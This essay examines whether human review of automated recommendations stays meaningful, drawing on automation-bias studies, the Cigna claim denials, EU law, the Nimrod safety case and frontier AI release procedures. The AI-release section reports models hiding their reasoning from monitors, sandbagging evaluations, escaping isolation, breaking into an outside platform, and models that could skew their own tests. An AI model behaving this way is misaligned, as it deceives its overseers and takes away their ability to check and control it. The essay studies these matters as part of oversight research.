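Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50 percent of serious flaws, and a tool catches 70 percent. If the reviewer acts on every correct flag and still catches half of what the tool misses, together they catch 85 percent. But if she becomes less vigilant when the tool flags nothing, in the same proportion as the breast-screening readers did, from 71 to 39, she catches only about 27 percent of what the tool misses, and the total is 78 percent.

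That is still much better than the reviewer alone. With a tool that catches only 20 percent of flaws, the total would be 42 percent, which is worse. In this example, the tool has to catch about 31 percent of flaws by itself before the pair outperforms the reviewer alone. An institution that buys a weak tool, expecting a person to catch the rest, could therefore end up with worse reviews than before. The real break-even point would depend on whether the flaws a tool misses are also hard for people to see.

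### The Cigna sign-offs

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer looks at the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, in which doctors apparently didn't. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PXDX, compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company accepted it, and sent claims that didn't match to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

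Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for those two months. Every month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

One patient, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Most patients never reach an outside review, and Cigna expected only about 5 percent to appeal.

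Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members then sued the company in federal court in California for failing to give claims the thorough and fair review that state rules require. Since January 2025, a California law has required a licensed clinician, not AI alone, to make such decisions after considering the patient's own circumstances.

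If the former employees are right, the company designed the process so that the software made the decision and a doctor's signature served only to satisfy a rule. This wasn't automation bias in the usual sense, because the doctors had no patient file in front of them that could have contradicted the software. Training them to be more skeptical would therefore not have changed much.

The comparison with Cigna is imperfect, because an ethics board handles far fewer cases than an insurer and PXDX used a fixed list instead of a language model. A company that reviews tens of thousands of product changes a year is more similar, particularly if it cuts reviewers as automated triage takes over. A bad sign-off would also be harder to discover there. Cigna's patients received a letter and could appeal, but a teenager who feels guilty after reading a cartoon tutor's messages doesn't know that anyone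 approved them.

### The effort and the risk of disagreeing

Reviewers with more time may still agree too readily if disagreeing is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so its overall accuracy was about the same.

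The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors they couldn't recognize without understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Most ethical problems resemble the second type. A small bonus for accuracy made no difference, but participants who were already skeptical of AI caught more errors.

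In many organizations, approving a project takes one click, while objecting takes a written reason and a meeting with an unhappy project team. Requiring a written reason for approvals too would even out the effort, although reviewers could soon ask a language model to write those reasons.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a key threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. They abandoned correct answers equally often with and without time pressure, in about 7 percent of assessments, but their estimates appeared to be further off when they were in a hurry.

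Reviewers also have to consider who will get the blame. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable either for following wrong AI advice or for ignoring correct advice. In a company, a reviewer usually risks more by overruling the tool than by agreeing with it. If she holds up the homework app's messages after the tool has cleared them, everyone can see the delay but not the distress she prevented. If she approves them and they hurt someone, she can say that the tool found no problem.

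Telling reviewers that they are accountable may not fix this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

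### Whether reviewers lose the skill

A reviewer who relies on a tool for years might get worse at noticing problems without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centers. In the three months before the centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in the colonoscopies they did without AI.

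The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI and showed no significant change afterwards. The trial was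 small and counted polyps instead of adenomas, so it weakens the Polish result but does not refute it.

Nobody has run a comparable study of ethics reviewers. A decline in their skill would be harder to notice, because a board member may review a few dozen studies a year and rarely learn what she missed, whereas doctors perform hundreds of colonoscopies and see what they find. Researchers can measure how skilled colonoscopists are to begin with, but no one has established how much skill ethics boards have to lose.

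### Dishonesty when people instruct machines

A manager who configures a review tool, or a team that uses one to draft its form, gives a machine instructions. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, on how delegating to a machine affects honesty. In the main task, people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. At most 16 percent were honest when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

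Setting a goal apparently let people benefit from a lie without asking for one. In the experiments, language models also followed openly dishonest instructions more often than human helpers did. Forbidding the specific form of cheating worked better than general reminders about ethics, but did not stop it completely.

These results apply more directly to the people who give instructions than to the reviewer who signs. A team could tell a drafting model to "get this approved" without writing a false sentence itself. An executive could get lenient reviews by telling the review tool to avoid unnecessary delays, without asking anyone to overlook a danger. However, misreporting a die roll is a much clearer lie than describing a product generously, and the employees would have to put their names to the result.

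### Green's argument against mandatory oversight

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that require or recommend it, and concluded that most evidence shows people can't do the job these policies give them. People follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Some US judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same risk score.

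Requiring human oversight can make a flawed tool look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk-scoring program called COMPAS when sentencing, partly because judges could depart from its scores. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all. Oversight can also shift blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who use it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though police leaders had chosen to use a system that he admitted was usually wrong.

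In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of court and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human judge. Adding a judge who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation removed this difference overall, even when the judge barely looked at the case, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. An organization could therefore gain much of the public credibility of human review by having someone sign off on AI recommendations after a cursory look.

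Green's evidence on human performance is less one-sided than his conclusion. He mentions that child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran an experiment with 1,559 Pakistani judges, some of whom received a language-model assistant and training in its use. Courts with a typical share of these judges resolved about 6 percent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But the judges used the assistant mainly for legal research and help with drafting, and they still wrote the decisions rather than approving a machine's verdict.

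Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that before a government agency uses a tool, it should justify using it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. A company could adopt the first two steps for a review tool without publishing anything about its products. It would be fair to ask for the same evidence from the human panel that the tool replaces, but few panels could provide it.

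### What the law counts as human involvement

European law has tried to distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias. But Skitka's students showed this bias even though they knew that their aid made mistakes.

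Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The list doesn't include the review of research proposals or product changes, so the article wouldn't cover most ethics review tools.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are "based solely on automated processing." Courts have therefore had to decide when a human's role is too small to count. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had made the decisions, but the court found their part was little more than symbolic. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a bank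 relies heavily on it, even though the bank formally decides whether to lend.

Both courts looked beyond the signature and asked what had determined the outcome. The same question is worth asking in ethics review, although these rulings cover decisions about individuals and would rarely apply to approving a project.

It is difficult to measure whether a reviewer has really checked an AI's recommendations. Green writes that, under European and British guidance, regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if people agree with it too often. But if a tool is right about 97 percent of projects, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 97 percent of the time, and a reviewer who never looks would agree 100 percent of the time. It would be hard to tell the two apart by how often they agree, and a rule based on agreement could push careful reviewers to object to sound projects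 just to look independent.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures that have reduced over-reliance in experiments. In one experiment, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to cut the carbohydrates in meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some people had to decide before seeing the advice, others had to wait for it, and others had to request it. All three groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who were given the advice with an explanation, but they still accepted some of it.

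The cadets and the tumor experts also gave their own answers first, and both groups showed fairly low rates of automation bias. Those experiments didn't test whether the order made a difference, though, and their rates aren't directly comparable with the mammography results.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy because they can make people rely on a tool even more. They seem to help mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out. A quotation from the consent form helps if the reviewer can click through to the surrounding text, but a fluent paragraph about why the risks are reasonable may only make her more confident in the recommendation.

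Having reviewers judge a project before they see the tool's report has drawbacks. People in the 2021 experiment disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice, as the cadets often did. The largest drawback is the time it takes. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to review a project unaided and 10 minutes to check the tool's report. For 2,000 projects, checking reports alone takes about 333 hours, reviewing without a tool takes 1,000 hours, and judging first takes about 1,333 hours because reviewers do both.

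An organization could limit the time this takes by requiring a first judgment only for high-risk projects and a random tenth of the rest. If that came to 400 of the 2,000 projects, the total would be about 533 hours. The first judgment can also be short. Before opening the tool's report on the homework app, a reviewer could read the messages and write down what worries her most, such as a lonely student feeling guilty at 11 p.m. If the report lists no concerns, she can ask why her worry isn't in it.

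## Release decisions at frontier AI developers

A senior executive usually signs off on the release of a new AI model, and the report she receives may summarize more tests than anyone could read. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have published their procedures for this decision, partly because California law and the EU's AI Act now require them to document how they assess severe risks.

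### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolated computer systems, then employees use it for ordinary work, and finally the company offers it to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

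Before giving employees a new model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, it adds more evaluations and automated attacks, and outside testers examine the most capable models. The results go into a system card, a public report on a model's abilities and safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, the model's ability to improve AI systems, and its use inside the company.

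Test results inform release decisions but don't determine them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, staff compare the model with risk tiers and form a "holistic judgment" about whether it has reached a new one. The company then has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could later invalidate that justification. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, top leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight.

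OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had often asked for more information. These requests suggest that the committee reads what it receives, but outsiders cannot tell how many delays the evidence warranted.

These procedures are narrower than a full ethics review. OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It covers cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and the company expects to manage much of that risk by monitoring models after release. A model that made teenagers lonelier would probably fall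 outside the framework, although OpenAI tests separately for some everyday harms.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar arrangements. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. A February 2026 rewrite added regular public risk reports. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, requires the company to review a safety case before launching a model that has reached a "critical capability level", meaning it could cause severe harm without extra protection. An internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough. Anthropic's approach makes it clearer who should answer for a bad decision, since a governance body can approve a model without any one member feeling responsible.

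### Where models do the screening

Models already create many of the tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model describes attacks by automated systems that look for ways around a model's refusals. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the systems that isolate new ones. Anthropic published the tool Petri in October 2025, after using early versions on its own models. In Petri, one model simulates the users and software that the tested model interacts with, and another scores the resulting conversation. Researchers wrote 111 short scenario instructions and ran them on 14 models.

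Models also grade results. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 Codex tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is fairly safe to infer that software raised most of those flags, because even at ten minutes per task, human review would have taken 9,000 hours, or about 113 people working full-time for two weeks.

Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that staff under time pressure had used the model itself to debug the software for evaluating it and to analyze the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it.

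Much less is public about who writes the final report. Staff at AI companies use models for most kinds of writing, so models probably draft or check parts of many risk reports, but this is a guess.

No developer is known to let a model make the release decision. The closest documented step is OpenAI's evaluation of a model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) before employees may use it. OpenAI calls this evaluation "blocking", so a bad result can keep the model out of internal use. Classifiers, programs that sort behavior into acceptable and suspicious, can also stop a model in the middle of a task. A good score does not release a model by itself. Meta's system for product changes, by contrast, can apparently clear a project without any expert reading it.

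Executives can weigh only the evidence that reaches them. If models write the test scenarios, grade the transcripts and summarize the findings, evidence of a dangerous pattern could be lost along the way. The executives would still have full authority to stop the release, but no reason to use it. Automation bias would make this worse, since a summary that shows no problems discourages people from looking further.

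### Judges that resemble the model they judge

Models from one developer often learn from similar data and feedback. Suppose this feedback taught both a new model and the older model evaluating it that a good assistant finds a way around obstacles. If the new model quietly works around a missing permission to finish a task, the older one may score this as resourceful.

Research on ordinary test questions suggests that models share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks among three wrong answers would match 33 percent of the time. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. Using a competitor's model as the judge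 therefore helps less than one might hope.

In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared nine model judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers that same year. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in the same family.

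When a model appears to favor its own answers, its judgment is sometimes accurate. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But in the cases that matter most to a release review, where the model's own answer was wrong, strong models tended to favor their own answers more than weak models did.

None of these studies tested whether a judge overlooks dangerous behavior, and all used models that are now old. Better judges will make fewer mistakes overall, but errors have been found to become more alike as models improve, so the remaining mistakes will probably be harder for a second model to catch.

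A newer problem is that the model being tested may hide what it is doing. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company found that GPT-6 Astra controlled this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected when researchers instructed it to, and it could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out assigned sabotage. In most of these tests, people had told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI's governance framework partly accounts for this by treating a single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

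### What people could never read

The best reply to these worries is that human-only review is no longer an option, because a serious flaw may appear in one conversation out of thousands and a model can act while nobody is awake to watch it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Automated monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, stopping the job took two and a half hours.

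Automated monitoring can also catch what formal tests miss. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods, after monitoring revealed behavior that pre-deployment tests had not shown. A longer test might have found the behavior earlier, but the testers would have needed to know how long to run it.

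Automated auditors have been useful but unreliable on hard investigations. In early 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. Later that year, the company gave the same problem to an AI agent, which solved it in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many separate attempts raised this to 42 percent. Expert teams with good access did better, but they might need days to audit one version of a model, while a company can run an automated audit on every version.

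Volume and variety solve different problems. Let b be the chance that a flaw lies in the judge's blind spot, q the chance that the judge notices a flaw outside the blind spot in any one transcript, and n the number of transcripts. The chance of catching the flaw is (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

Suppose a flaw shows up in 5 percent of transcripts (q), and a related model with a 30 percent chance of being blind to it (b) reads all 54,000. The model has a 70 percent chance of catching the flaw, and reading a million more transcripts would not help. People with a b of 10 percent who read only 20 transcripts have a 58 percent chance. If their blind spots are independent of the model's, the chance that at least one of the two reviews catches the flaw is 87 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a few hours of human reading can add a lot to a huge automated audit, provided that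 people read the raw transcripts instead of the model's summary.

### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

Frontier developers increasingly want to organize their safety evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That would move the check from release to training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigor that engineers apply to aircraft or nuclear plants.

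On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had reached a very hot duct. All 14 people on board died. The *Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the plane's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish."

The defense company BAE Systems wrote most of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. When BAE presented the work to the Ministry of Defence in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation to do further work. Haddon-Cave's review found that BAE's representatives let the ministry believe the task was complete. The ministry's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and signed off the work without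 reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, supported the sign-off without having read any of the reports.

The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the risk of a catastrophic fire as tolerable. Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to complete. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

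This decoupling had fatal results and involved no AI. A simple program could have counted the open hazards and blocked anyone from closing the file while any remained. A language model could have read every report before the meeting, which QinetiQ did not do. But somebody who wanted the task finished could also have asked the model to complete the open entries, and it might have replaced "further work required" with a persuasive paragraph on why the fire risk was tolerable.

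A new AI model has no decades-long safety record, and developers rely heavily on whether it behaves better than the last one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on a real incident, that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model could be much better than Sol and still not be safe enough, and a test based on one incident may miss other kinds of failure.

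When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed one unresolved hazard, that its monitors had become less reliable. BAE gave its customer no such warning. But OpenAI's leaders released the model anyway, so safety depended on their judgment that other safeguards would compensate. Readers of the safety overview can at least dispute that judgment.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the worried staff

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision on September 28. ChatGPT and Codex were due to start using the model in October, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its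 predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether a model stays within its permissions and whether it reports its own actions.

A bad test result apparently led OpenAI not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, at some cost to the company. A pure rubber stamp would have let the model through. The decision also took judgment. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it could be monitored less reliably than its predecessor, so no fixed rule against getting worse would have produced both decisions. Treating the two cases differently can be defended because GPT-6 Astra was better behaved but harder to monitor, while GPT-6.1 Astra was worse behaved.

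Outsiders can't calculate a detection rate from one stopped model, because they don't know how many seriously flawed models OpenAI's reviewers let through. OpenAI also gave up less by stopping GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by stopping a first release, since customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. The company was also under unusual scrutiny because in July its models had escaped their isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement.

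A week after that release, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described internal models so powerful that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the monitors, which would undermine much of the evidence in a release report.

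These fears concern unreleased models, so they are not evidence that either company has approved a dangerous one. Mills doesn't describe executives overruling their safety staff to launch a model. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But they also know things that outsiders don't, and there are more than two dozen of them, too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. If they expect their leaders to give in when a valuable model fails its tests, they may also stop raising concerns. Employees in the corporate surveys similarly reacted badly to programs that seemed to exist to protect top management.

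Both accounts could be accurate. A company can shelve a minor upgrade in September and still find it very hard to shelve a model that is far ahead of competitors' models. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and its spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

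Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports this. The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never planned to release, so a perfect release review would not have prevented the attack. That is why reviews before internal use matter, but there is less outside pressure to do them well because customers and competitors never see the models involved.

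Outsiders may soon get a better view of release decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The published protocols do provide for discussions with employees, who may know what a release report left out.

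## How to test whether a review still works

Outside assessors and internal auditors usually start with a review's existing records. These rarely include a detection rate, because the flaws that a review misses aren't recorded. The records can still give some indirect signs of whether the review affects what an organization does, though people can game all of these signs.

### What a review's own records show

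The most direct sign that a review still works is how many projects change because of it, not counting those where the team changed only the description. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) checked for this at the AI conference ICLR, whose reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. The study found later public versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. In 217 of them, the authors had changed nothing visible in response to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly reworded the paper. Only 76, or 17 percent, had new methods or procedures, such as removing people's identifiers or restricting access to data.

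The team also read 25 complete review histories. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. The study leaves out accepted papers, as well as projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some of the flags may also have been mistaken, so 17 percent is a poor estimate of the total effect. The finding is still a good reason to check a project again some months after approval. For example, the team behind the hypothetical homework app could promise in March to put a weekly limit on its messages, then remove the limit in June.

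An organization can test whether reviewers add anything to a tool's recommendations by counting how often they overrule it in each direction. Suppose reviewers overrule a tool 60 times in a year, and in 58 of those cases they clear a project that the tool had flagged. The reviewers are then mostly helping projects get past the tool. A more even split suggests that they also look hard at projects the tool didn't flag. It doesn't show that their decisions were right, so a second group should judge a sample of the overruled cases without knowing what the tool or the reviewers decided. The counts can also be gamed, since reviewers with a target for overrides could meet it with trivial objections, and a manager could avoid embarrassing overrides by setting the tool to flag fewer projects.

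The time spent on each case is informative mainly when it is very short. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was too short for reviewers to have read the patient's file, but a reviewer who takes an hour may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages are also easy to manipulate. Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that some boards start the clock when an application arrives and others when staff consider it complete, and that no standard score adjusts for a study's complexity. He recommends looking at the whole distribution and the outliers. If a board spends no longer on its hardest studies than on its easiest, it probably isn't thinking much about the hard ones.

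Written reasons are better evidence than review times, but many boards keep them short. Rosenfeld attributes this to worries about privacy and liability. He wants boards to check whether similar studies get similar decisions and to explain any differences. He finds unthinking consistency as troubling as arbitrary variation. A language model can now write plausible reasons for any decision, so an auditor should test whether the reasons fit the case. She could remove the project names from 20 sets of reasons and ask a colleague to match each set to its project. If the colleague can't, the reasons are probably too generic to have been the basis for the decisions.

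An organization can also count the concerns people raise without being prompted by the form or the tool. If that number falls sharply after the organization adopts a tool, people may have stopped looking for problems, but they may also be afraid to speak, or projects may have improved. Rosenfeld suggests regularly asking board members whether they feel their colleagues hear their views.

A steady number of concerns is hard to interpret too. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which participants acted as IRB members and judged 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants started rejecting more of the ambiguous ones. Employees could keep raising as many concerns as before even as the projects improved.

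The number of problems found after launch is the figure closest to what the people at risk care about, but a company can easily keep it low by not investigating complaints.

### Why it is hard to count the harm a review prevents

Researchers who study IRBs have spent years on this difficulty. In 2018, specialists in research oversight founded a consortium called AEREO to evaluate and improve the effectiveness of IRBs, according to *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research*. According to the consortium's statement on a University of Pennsylvania website, researchers have studied the burdens of ethics review well but its benefits very little. One reason is that the harms a board prevents leave no evidence. The studies in AEREO's *Publications and Completed Projects*, including "We measure what we can measure", cover subjects such as the instruments for assessing a board's quality,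 the use of outside experts and ways to summarize past decisions.

In 2023, after the GAO criticized the lack of measures of effectiveness, HHS consulted SACHRP, the committee that advises it on protecting research participants. SACHRP (2023) recommended more money for inspections, training and peer review, and grants for research into better measures. It conceded that the existing standards are only proxies for effectiveness. Federal inspectors tend to record whether enough members attended a meeting or whether a consent form lacked a required element, and are unlikely to object that a study's risks outweighed its benefits.

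Coleman and Bouësseau made a similar complaint 15 years earlier in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (2008), arguing that audits and accreditation mainly examine structure and process. More inspections of the same type would therefore be of limited help. Independent boards had reviewed about half of the research that the Food and Drug Administration regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect. The agency told the GAO that it now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

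Outcomes are hard to attribute to a board even when someone records them. SACHRP thinks that abuses of the kind that led to IRBs have probably become rarer, but better training for researchers and greater openness could also explain this. Separating the causes would require a randomized trial or something like it, in which some studies went ahead without review, and few people would volunteer for those studies.

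Chance adds to the problem. Luke Gelinas, who chairs review boards at the commercial company Advarra, explained at a federal webinar that participants can be harmed in a study that a board reviewed well, and that a careless board may approve studies that happen to harm no one (OHRP and FDA, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, 2024). If a board approves ten badly designed studies, each with a 5 percent chance of seriously hurting someone, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that nobody is seriously hurt.

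Gelinas proposed asking whether the board's members were justified in approving a study, given the information they had. Experts could answer that from the files, but they would miss whatever the researchers had left out. Holly Taylor of the National Institutes of Health, who moderated the webinar, warned against judging boards by their consistency, since they can have good reasons to differ.

Any measure can also distort reviewers' work. SACHRP compared this danger to schools that teach "to the standard" and neglect everything else. It concluded that a measure should fit the purpose of the review as closely as possible. A test of whether reviewers notice a serious flaw fits that purpose better than most measures.

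### Airport screening and the problem of rare targets

Airports test screeners every day by using software to add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, which the screener has to spot. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, these false threats make targets less rare, measure screeners' performance, and give them feedback that they would otherwise almost never get. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, notes that if somebody already knew the right answer in each real case, nobody would need the screener. Ethics reviewers lack feedback for a similar reason, but the person who writes an invented case knows the right answer.

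Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also examine fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there when targets are rare. In real work, radiologists have missed as many as 30 percent of targets and baggage screeners as many as 95 percent, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

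Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including searching in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people screen everything. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

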